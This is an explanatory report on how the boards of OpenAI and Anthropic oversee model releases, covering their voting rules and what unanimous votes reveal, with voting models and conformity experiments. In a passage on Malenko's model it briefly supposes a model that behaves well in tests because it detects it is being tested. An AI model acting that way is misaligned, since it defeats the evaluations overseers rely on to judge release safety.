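# What board dissent and unanimity reveal about safety oversight at AI labs

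## How AI lab boards oversee safety and what outsiders can see of it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have a board of directors, a small group with legal authority over the company. Directors usually leave daily business to a chief executive, but they choose that executive, approve the largest transactions and supervise serious risks. At an AI lab, those risks include a new model helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a model acting against the wishes of the people running it. Directors can disagree sharply about these matters, but outsiders seldom hear of it because boards meet in private and companies announce decisions without saying who voted how.

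When an AI lab announces that its board approved the release of a new model, outsiders learn little more than that the proposal got enough votes to pass. On a board of seven, the vote may have been unanimous or four to three, and the chief executive may have settled the matter by telephone a week earlier. Even if the vote is reported as unanimous, the directors may have studied the evidence and agreed, kept quiet about their doubts, or argued beforehand and voted only on the version they settled on. How well outsiders can tell these cases apart depends on how boards vote and what they write down. It also depends on whether the board votes on releases at all, and under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, it mostly does not have to.

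### What a vote puts on the record

Boards normally decide by majority. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and under Delaware's default rule a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the number who must attend for the meeting to count) and a majority of those present carries a motion. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can bind the company. A company can set higher thresholds in its charter or bylaws. Abstaining is much less confrontational than voting against a motion, but it has the same effect under the default rule because the motion needs a majority of the directors present. Researchers who count dissents therefore always count recorded votes against, and some also count recorded abstentions.

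A secretary or lawyer drafts the minutes of a board meeting, which normally record who attended, what papers the directors received, what the board resolved and a sentence or two on the discussion. A director who wants a dissent in the minutes generally has to ask for it, so silence tends to be recorded as agreement. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, the template for company law in many US states, a director who attended counts as having agreed unless the minutes record the dissent or the director gives prompt written notice of it. Delaware has a narrower provision, for unlawful dividends and share purchases. The minutes stay inside the company. A court can order the company to produce them, and a shareholder in a Delaware company can demand to inspect them for a proper purpose, usually under a promise of confidentiality, but the public has no right to see them.

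Unanimous board votes can result from a rule or a norm. A unanimity rule formally requires every member to agree before a decision passes. A unanimity norm is an unwritten expectation that members vote together even though a majority would be enough. The rule gives each member a veto, so a decision that passes at least shows that nobody objected strongly enough to use it. Under the norm, a lone opponent can't block the decision, and voting no would affect only their relations with the other directors, so they may well vote yes.

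Delaware boards often act by written consent instead of holding a meeting, which they can do only if every director consents. OpenAI's safety committee draws its authority from such a document, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company identifies as a "Unanimous Written Consent" of September 15, 2024. The word "unanimous" refers to the procedure. It shows that no director refused, but it is poor evidence that every director was enthusiastic, because a board with one holdout could have passed the same resolution by majority at a meeting and recorded it under a different title.

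### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards. One runs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other runs OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not object. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The Foundation holds only 26% of the equity, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), but it controls the PBC through a special class of shares.

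The Foundation's board formally supervises the PBC's board, but the two have had nearly the same members. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a May 2026 analysis by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the PBC's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worried that people who hold both posts will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap also means that when the Foundation's board endorses something the PBC's board has already endorsed, the second vote adds little independent judgment.

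The attorneys general asked for some separation between the two boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to reach at least two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. Kolter also has observation rights, which let him attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees and receive whatever its directors receive. A PBC board vote on a release would not record either man's opinion, even if he argued it strongly in the meeting.

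Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, an ordinary release begins with an internal Safety Advisory Group rather than either board. The group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the memorandum, the SSC can require extra safeguards or halt the release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters.

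On most questions, a PBC's directors weigh profit against purpose, but OpenAI's charter bars its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. On those issues they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the two agreements and judged this one the most important. Under this rule, the board could not properly cite the quarter's revenue in answer to a director who opposed a release on safety grounds.

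The memorandum does not specify how the SSC votes, how many members it has or how many must agree before a halt takes effect, and it does not require anyone to report a split. Outsiders can see the power to halt only when someone uses it. If a model comes out on schedule, they cannot tell whether the committee voted unanimously to allow the release, split narrowly or never voted. California's attorney general can see somewhat more than the public. OpenAI must give that office a copy of the contract behind the approval right and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet its staff twice a year. A disagreement could come up at one of those meetings, but the agreement does not require anyone to raise it.

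### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), fills most of the seven seats on Anthropic's single board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and whose backgrounds range from AI safety to national security. The trust holds a class of shares that has no economic value but gives it the right to elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained, and is now four of the seven. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four serving trustees in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security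 think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs. The fifth place had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other large block of power. A company they own holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed two days before trading began in November 2026. Those votes cover the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not the trust's four seats, though Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that one of the four needs additional approval. The founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote and still face a board on which the trust's appointees outnumber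 theirs.

In early October 2026, one of the board's seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's charter as it stood before the listing, listed six sitting directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the one elected by investors with preferred shares. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Under that charter, the chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, and an announcement that "the board approved" the release would have been accurate.

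The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. A majority of two is two, so unless one member has a casting vote, the committee's size makes every decision it adopts unanimous.

A supermajority of stockholders can also end the LTBT and remove the directors it appointed, a check on the trust that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. After Anthropic filed for its listing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter think such a switch is wise. They argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can do too much, although the usual complaint is that they will do too little. Their main case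 is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors had power to override its owner, Unilever, on the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company's Israeli licence would not be renewed. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

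Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to deter Anthropic's guardians from anything similar. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. By their count, only two firms have ever fully insulated such guardians from investors: Anthropic and OpenAI, whose board removed Altman in 2023 and soon took him back. The kill switch also gives a director a reason to keep her objection to a release private, or to drop it, because voting against the release could set off a campaign to abolish the body that appointed her. The Ben & Jerry's case gives some idea of how long a serious disagreement can stay hidden.

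Sharma reviewed the October version of Anthropic's filing and found no clear final vote in its process for releasing models. A team of specialists examines each model before release for abilities that would help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Sharma writes that the safety and risk committee "helps oversee" this work. Stokel-Walker could not readily tell from the prospectus who makes the final decision on a dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board.

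The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risk, sets out how the company prepares and reviews the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft each report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development and release plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision only after it is made, together with the report and the internal criticism.

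Ordinarily, then, the directors have nothing to vote on. A director who thinks the executives got it wrong can complain, or try to persuade the others to overrule or replace the chief executive, but starting that fight is much harder than casting a vote. The exception is when a major part of the case for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' systems pose anyway. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy's text on this step doesn't set a voting threshold for either body.

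News that Anthropic's board had approved a Risk Report would be informative mainly because the board's approval is not usually required. It would suggest that the company was relying on the comparison with its competitors, but would reveal very little about whether the directors found that comparison convincing.

The public can also learn of a decision to hold back from a lab's chief executive. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in an essay.

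Google, Meta and xAI have a simpler power structure, centred on their founders. Google's AI lab is part of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way and can replace a director who votes against him. Elon Musk controls xAI. Anthropic's founders have also borrowed from this approach. Lichtenberg (2026) drew the comparison in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* when the company filed. But Anthropic's founders share power with a trust that appoints most of the board.

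### What reaches the public

Outsiders know a fair amount about who holds these offices and what powers they have, but almost nothing about how anyone has used those powers. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies are "not required to make very much public", and much of what is known about OpenAI and Anthropic came out because a regulator or a stock listing required it. OpenAI's commitments are in writing because two attorneys general wanted them to be. The LTBT's terms were still secret on October 22, 2026, when Bilanz ran *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article on the trust's opacity. Four days later the trust agreement was on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Outsiders can now read the agreement, but enforcing it is much harder. By Sharma's reading, outside shareholders who want to sue over its terms must hold at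 least 10% of a defined pool of votes continuously for at least a year.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. A listed company must also report a director's departure, and certain disagreements behind it, under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a securities filing. The item doesn't require a report when a director objects but stays on the board.

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than most companies do. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length, claim by claim, about whether its models might cause catastrophic harm, and the trustees contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must address where they disagree with the company's main claims and why, and Anthropic asks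 them to publish their findings. The policy's governance rules contain no equivalent for directors or trustees, so a director's disagreement can remain in unpublished minutes or go unrecorded.

The table covers decisions about safety and releases as of December 2026. "None known" means that neither company is known to publish the item routinely, though lawsuits and leaks can still reveal individual documents.

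| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Public for both boards and the SSC's chair | Public for the board, the LTBT and the safety and risk committee |
| Committee charters | In part: the California memorandum sets out the SSC's main powers | In part: the trust agreement is on file, and the prospectus outlines the safety and risk committee's role |
| Vote totals | None known | None known |
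| Named dissents | None known | None known |
| Reasons | The company's, including a yearly public report on its mission; no individual director's | The company's, in redacted Risk Reports, plus a yearly commentary from the LTBT; no individual director's |
| Minutes | None known | None known |

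## What voting models say a unanimous vote reveals

A unanimous vote to release a model is reassuring only if a worried director would probably have voted no. Economists and political scientists have studied this condition with formal models. They specify what each voter knows, what each voter wants and what each voter loses by dissenting, then work out how the voters would vote. In most of the models, pressure to agree makes votes less informative, though in an important one, some pressure improves a board's decisions.

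### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose three directors vote on a model release that has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Each director sees a problem with probability 0.5 if the release is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe (a false alarm). A director who sees a problem votes no with probability v, and otherwise keeps quiet and votes yes. Directors who see no problem always vote yes. Assume also that among unsafe releases, and likewise among safe ones, each director is equally likely to object whether or not another does.

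On an outspoken board, v might be 0.9. If the release is unsafe, each director objects with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so all three vote yes with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.166. If the release is safe, each objects with probability 0.045, and all three vote yes with probability 0.955 × 0.955 × 0.955, or about 0.871. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures with the initial 10%:

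Risk after a unanimous vote = (0.1 × 0.166) ÷ (0.1 × 0.166 + 0.9 × 0.871) ≈ 0.02

The probability that at least one director objects is 0.834 if the release is unsafe and 0.129 if it is safe. A unanimous vote therefore lowers the estimated probability that the release is unsafe from 10% to about 2%, while any dissent raises it to about 42%.

Now suppose the same directors are just as perceptive but object to only one in twenty of the problems they see, so v = 0.05.

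| | Outspoken board (v = 0.9) | Quiet board (v = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three vote yes, if unsafe | 16.6% | 92.7% |
| Chance that all three vote yes, if safe | 87.1% | 99.3% |
| Share of all votes with a dissent | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| Risk after a unanimous vote | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| Risk after any dissent | 41.8% | 52.1% |

On the quiet board, a unanimous vote leaves the risk at about 9%, nearly where it started. A dissent raises it to about 52%, but dissent appears in only 1.4% of votes, and 93% of unsafe releases go through without one. A unanimous vote is informative only if directors who disagree are likely to say so, and the vote count doesn't show how likely that was.

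A lone no vote raises the risk to 51% on the quiet board, but only to 27% on the board of three outspoken directors. Outspoken directors are more likely to object when they see a problem, so the other two directors' failure to object is stronger evidence that they saw nothing.

An outsider usually doesn't know which kind of board is voting. If the two kinds seem equally likely, one unanimous vote lowers the risk to about 6%. But after ten unanimous votes on separate proposals, the chance that the board is the quiet kind is 89%, and an eleventh unanimous vote lowers the risk only to 8.7%. A long unanimous record therefore makes each new unanimous vote less reassuring. Such a record could also have an innocent explanation, that management brings only sound proposals to the board, and an outsider can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

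The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the three outspoken directors all rely on the same staff report, so that either all of them see the problem or none does, a unanimous vote leaves the risk at about 5.5% instead of 2%. This case is probably closer to the situation at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff assess the model and directors mostly read the results.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people voice their doubts in groups, and *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines how individual directors voted. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish votes that could be used to estimate v for their boards, so outsiders have to infer it from the directors' incentives.

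### Directors who fear the chief executive

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, offered an early explanation of why v might be low: directors who oppose the chief executive and lose the vote may also lose their seats. As Malenko (2010) describes the model in *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards*, a board made up of the chief executive and two outside directors decides whether to fire the chief executive. He votes to keep his job, so he is fired only if both outside directors vote against him. If only one does, he stays and the dissenter is penalized. Directors are therefore reluctant to vote against him even when their private information about him is bad.

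This reluctance can be strong. Suppose that a successful dismissal is worth B to a director, a failed attempt harms her by D, and her colleague will vote for dismissal with probability r. She gains on average from voting against the chief executive only if rB is greater than (1 − r)D. If losing her seat after a failed attempt would hurt her four times as much as a successful dismissal would help, she has to be more than 80% sure of her colleague's vote. Both directors may therefore want the chief executive gone and still vote to keep him, because neither is sure enough of the other, and the minutes would record a unanimous vote of confidence.

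*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) extended the idea to boards of any size, mostly under majority voting. Each director receives a private signal about the chief executive's ability, and owns shares, which gives them a reason to remove a bad chief executive. When there is no penalty for dissent, directors vote according to their signals, and under reasonable conditions a simple majority vote uses their combined information efficiently. When the penalty is large compared with what directors stand to lose on their shares, the board can keep a chief executive whom most members privately think incompetent. A larger board has more information, but a dissenter on it needs more allies.

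Good public news can make the problem worse in this model. A director with private doubts who sees strong published results expects the others to back the chief executive, so she keeps her doubts to herself. A good score on a public safety test could have the same effect on a director who is uneasy about a release.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu think the argument also covers decisions, such as a takeover, where the chief executive keeps his job whichever way the vote goes. This requires the further assumption that he can punish dissenters less when the majority has voted against him. A vote on releasing an AI model would be this kind of decision, and their voting model fits a board that decides by majority.

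How well Warther's model fits an AI lab depends on who can remove the directors. The directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have less to fear from Dario Amodei than Warther's outside directors have from their chief executive. Giving directors shares also may not make them more willing to speak up about safety. In Warther's model, a director with more shares is more willing to speak because she loses money if a bad chief executive stays. But a director with a large stake in an AI lab may also lose money if the lab holds back a profitable AI model.

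### Committees that protect their reputations

Directors may keep quiet even if nobody can punish them, because open disagreement makes them look less competent. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled a committee whose members want to make the right decision and also to seem well informed. They found that such a committee shows a united front to outsiders.

The mechanism is clearest in the two-member version in Visser and Swank's (2005) working paper. The committee decides whether to go ahead with a project that looks slightly bad at the outset. An able member reads the project correctly, and any other member's opinion is no better than a coin toss. Members don't know whether they themselves are able. They exchange views and then vote, and outsiders judge their competence without ever learning how the project would have turned out.

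Two able members always agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is not able. If half of all potential members are able, outsiders will put the chance that a given member is able at 60% if they learn that the two agreed, and at 33% if they learn that the two disagreed. Once the committee has made its decision, the member who won the argument therefore wants to hide the disagreement as much as the member who lost. Since every committee would claim to have agreed, outsiders learn nothing from the claim and can judge the members only by the decision.

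Concern for reputation can also distort the decision. Suppose the project deserves to go ahead only if both members think well of it. Approving it is then a sign that they agreed, and raises their reputations from 50% to 60%. Rejecting it may mean that they disagreed, and lowers their reputations to about 45%. Members who care enough about looking able will therefore sometimes approve a project on conflicting evidence. The bias reverses if the project looks good at the outset, because rejecting it then takes more agreement and so makes the members look more able.

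In the model, approval and rejection reflect equally well on committee members when their number is odd and a simple majority of favourable opinions is the right standard. No member then has a reason to vote against the evidence. But members still prefer to look united, so a unanimous vote can hide disagreement even when the decision is sound.

Visser and Swank acknowledge that some people gain from dissent. An academic on an advisory committee may want to look like an independent thinker, and a member who represents a group may want to show that he followed its instructions. A safety researcher on an AI lab's board might likewise have colleagues who would respect her for opposing a release. If so, her silence would be more informative than a banker's.

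Publishing the votes might not reveal the discussion behind them. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) predicts that a committee forced to publish transcripts will hold its real discussion in a meeting beforehand.

Publishing votes can also change how people vote. *Decision Making in Committees* (Levy 2007) compares committees that reveal individual votes with committees that reveal only the result, when members want to advance their careers. If votes are secret, outsiders have to judge every member by the group's decision, and members then tend to follow existing biases. For instance, if a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. In Levy's 2005 working paper, this effect disappears once votes are public. Levy also finds that secrecy, combined with the right voting rule, may produce better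 decisions than publicity.

A plain majority rule has no such bias, but the rules of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might, since the company's memorandum with California doesn't specify the voting threshold. If a halt requires more than a majority and votes are secret, Levy's result suggests that members would vote for a halt less often than they would in public. If a release requires a supermajority instead, the result suggests that secrecy would lead members to vote against release more often.

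In later models, whether votes should be public depends on how biased the members are and how much they fear blame. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, find that public votes lead to better decisions than secret votes when members' biases are large, and worse decisions when they are small. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) study members who fear that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. Some of this fear improves the group's decision, but too much is a reason to keep votes secret. A published tally may therefore differ from the one the same directors would have produced in a secret vote.

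### When the rule itself requires unanimity

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a unanimity rule can make rash decisions more likely, even though any one doubter can block them. The paper models a jury that can convict only if every juror votes guilty.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent can reason that if her vote matters, everyone else thinks the defendant is guilty. Her own doubt then seems mistaken, so she may vote to convict. But the other jurors can reason the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than she supposes. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing her approach, jurors who see evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and jurors who see evidence of innocence sometimes do too.

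Let n be the number of jurors, p the chance that each one's private evidence points the right way, and q the probability of guilt above which a juror wants to convict. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict with probability

σ = (Kp − (1 − p)) ÷ (p − K(1 − p)), where K = [(1 − q)(1 − p) ÷ (qp)]^(1/(n − 1))

whenever this comes out between 0 and 1. The expression for K comes from the fact that a juror who mixes her votes must be exactly undecided when hers is the deciding vote.

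For a jury of seven with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, K is about 0.87 and σ about 0.70, so a juror who sees evidence of innocence still votes guilty 70% of the time. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 0.79, and the chance that all seven do so is 0.79⁷, or about 19%. If each juror voted only on her own evidence, that chance would be about one in 4,600. The same jury lets a guilty defendant go 48% of the time. Under majority rule, these jurors do best to vote on their own evidence, and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals each happen about 13% of the time. Enlarging the jury to twelve under the unanimity rule raises the rate of wrongful convictions to about 21%.

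A 7–0 vote to convict implies a 99.7% probability of guilt if jurors vote honestly under majority rule. Under the unanimity rule, the same vote implies a probability of 73%, barely above the 70% that a single juror's evidence would justify.

For a board, "convict" corresponds to approving a release and "innocent" to the release being unsafe. The result has little bearing on ordinary board votes, because boards usually decide by majority. A director's vote on a board of seven matters when the other six have split three to three, and her own evidence should then settle the question. Even unanimous written consent fits the model poorly, since a majority can pass the same resolution at a meeting. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee do have to agree, but with two voters and the numbers used above, σ falls to zero and the distortion disappears.

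A strong objection to the model is that jurors talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication, or the possibility of a mistrial, and found general conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity beats every other rule. If people share a goal and can tell each other what they know, they end up with the same information and the voting rule hardly matters. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some had thought.

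### Agreement as a sign of a shared fault

Voters who are honest and free to speak can still all agree for a bad reason. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out how a hidden fault that affects every witness changes the value of their agreement. In one of their examples, a witness at a fair police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

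Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are biased. If three witnesses out of three identify him, confidence in his guilt rises to about 94%. With more unanimous witnesses it falls, reaching about 59% with ten, and no number of them can raise confidence to 95%. Ten witnesses with fallible memories would hardly ever all pick the same man in a fair line-up, so if they do, a biased line-up is the more likely explanation.

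Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, explains the rule as a defence against capture, meaning that some outside power has dictated the verdict. A captured court convicts unanimously whatever the truth, so a single dissent is good evidence that the judges were free. In Dewan's model, a vote with at least one dissent is as informative as it would be on an honest court, while a unanimous one multiplies the odds of guilt by only

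((1 − λ)pⁿ + λ) ÷ ((1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ)

where λ is the probability of capture, n the number of judges and p the chance that a free judge votes correctly. With seven judges and p = 0.7, a six-to-one vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 69. A unanimous vote would multiply them by 377 if capture were impossible, but by only 9 if there is a 1% chance of it. The dissent strengthens the case for conviction as soon as the chance of capture exceeds about one in a thousand.

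The effect is strong in these examples because honest agreement is rare. Boards normally approve proposals, so a unanimous approval is not suspicious by itself. In the opening example, the outspoken board was unanimous 80% of the time, and a captured board would be unanimous every time, so one unanimous vote does little to distinguish them. Many unanimous votes in a row can distinguish them, as the run of ten did.

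A shared blind spot matters more for a board than a dictated result does. If the board had twelve outspoken directors instead of three, with the same abilities, their unanimous approval would cut the risk of an unsafe release from 10% to about 0.015%. But suppose there were also a 5% chance that the staff's tests were so faulty that no director would see a problem, whether or not the release was safe. The same vote would then leave the risk at about 0.9%, some sixty times higher. Adding more directors who read the same test results would barely lower that risk, but adding one with a separate source of information could lower it more. This argument doesn't depend on the voting rule, so it also applies fully to boards that decide by majority.

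### How pressure to conform can improve the discussion

In most of these models, pressure to agree hides what directors know. Malenko (2014), in the published version of her paper, argues that this pressure can also lead directors to share what they know. Directors can talk before they vote, and a director who dreads being outvoted has a good reason to persuade the others first.

In Malenko's example, the chief executive favours a merger, but one director knows something bad about it. Under a secret ballot, she can vote no without risk. Raising the matter takes effort and may annoy people, so she may never mention it, and the merger then passes with one anonymous vote against. Under an open ballot, the chief executive would see a lone no vote was hers, which makes her less willing to dissent alone. She therefore has a strong incentive to explain the problem to her colleagues before the meeting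 so that they vote with her, and the board is better informed as a result.

In the model in the 2010 version of the paper, each of N directors privately knows one number, x, and the best decision for the company is the sum of these numbers. The company's loss is the squared distance between the board's decision and the best one. Before the vote, a director can make the others fully understand her number, but doing so takes effort. Each director then names a preferred decision, and the board adopts each director's choice with probability 1/N, which gives them equal influence. A director also incurs a penalty for differing from the others, equal to r times the squared distance between her choice and the average of theirs.

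If the directors can't talk before they vote, the pressure only does harm. Each director gives her own information a weight of only 1 ÷ (1 + Nr). On a board of seven with r = 1, that weight is one eighth, so seven directors with serious doubts could make nearly the same bland choice.

When they can talk, the calculation changes. A director who keeps a serious concern to herself must either stand apart at the vote or go along with a decision she knows to be wrong, and persuading the others spares her both. If all the directors want what is best for the company, Malenko's equations imply that sharing a piece of information x is worth

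x² × (1 − 1 ÷ (N(1 + Nr)))

to the director who has it, before she subtracts the cost of explaining it. The value rises with r, so more pressure makes smaller concerns worth raising. While the pressure is slight, this incentive grows in proportion to r, but the damage to the vote grows only with the square of r. That is why Malenko finds that at least some pressure to conform is good for a board. Very strong pressure can still do more harm than good, because the concerns that remain unspoken then have almost no effect on the vote.

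The formula also suggests that the benefit is modest on a board of ordinary size. Going from no pressure to unlimited pressure doubles the value of speaking up on a body of two, but raises it by only a sixth on a board of seven, because a director with one vote in seven already has good reason to persuade the other six.

An important assumption is that the pressure applies to voting but not to talking. Malenko defends it by pointing out that directors can talk when the chief executive is out of the room, and that a director who brings solid evidence doesn't look foolish. This is plausible for an overpriced merger, where a director can show her colleagues the valuation. It is less plausible when a director sincerely worries that a new model behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, since she may have no evidence to show them.

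Malenko and the more pessimistic models also differ over the difficulty of communication. In one version of Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors can share their information with some difficulty, and the board stays too passive as long as that difficulty is significant. Malenko agrees that directors will hold discussions only if doing so isn't too difficult. She therefore emphasizes executive sessions, meetings of the outside directors without management, which the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq made compulsory for listed companies in 2003. The directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had very little contact between board meetings, according to a US Senate report that she cites. With so little contact, pressure to conform would mostly have led them to stay silent.

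Malenko's model fits majority boards reasonably well, although it represents the vote only loosely. She chose this approach partly because boards tend to keep talking when they are evenly split and to vote once most directors agree. A unanimous vote is strong evidence of a good decision if the discussion has gone well, because the directors then all have the same information. If discussion took too much effort, the vote may still be unanimous but mean very little. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether Anthropic's directors had met without Dario Amodei to discuss a release, and how long they had with the evidence, than from knowing that they voted seven to nil.

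A director's known leanings can also make silence informative. Malenko considers a director known to favour a proposal. The others expect him to give every argument he can find for it, so if he says nothing, they conclude he has found none. The same should hold for a director known to be cautious about AI. If she raises no objection to a release, her colleagues can reasonably infer that she looked for a problem and didn't find one, provided she had the time and access to look.

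Directors with less influence over a decision have more reason to share what they know, because their information affects the outcome only if others act on it. A non-voting observer, such as Zico Kolter on the board of OpenAI's business arm, is an extreme case because he can influence that board's votes only by persuading its directors.

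## Experiments on dissent and conformity in groups

Voting models require an estimate of how often people who see a problem say so. Psychologists and economists have measured this in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly with students. Their results suggest that a group can agree on something wrong in three ways. A member may hide a view she still holds, change her view after hearing the others, or fail to mention a fact that would have changed the decision, perhaps because she doesn't realize that nobody else knows it. People often call all three groupthink, but a published vote might expose a hidden view and will almost never expose an unmentioned fact.

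### One person against a unanimous group

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested 123 male college students, each in a room with six to eight others whom the experimenter had secretly coached. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Without pressure, people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. But on 12 of the 18 rounds, the coached students all gave the same wrong answer, and on those rounds the real subjects answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, while some went along nearly every time.

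Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. If this carries over to boards, a lone doubter among four directors faces about as much pressure as one among sixteen.

Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room broke the unanimity by giving correct answers. Dissenters who gave wrong answers also reduced errors. When the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, the subjects' error rate fell to 9%. A dissenter who chose a line between the majority's answer and the correct one helped less, cutting the majority's effect by about a third.

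In the worked example of three directors voting on a release, v was the chance that a director who sees a problem votes no. Based on Asch's figures, v would be about 63% for a director alone and 91% for one with an ally. The figures also suggest that objections come in clusters, whereas the example treated them as independent. If so, a lone no vote after an open discussion is fairly good evidence that the other directors saw no problem, because they had an ally and still voted yes.

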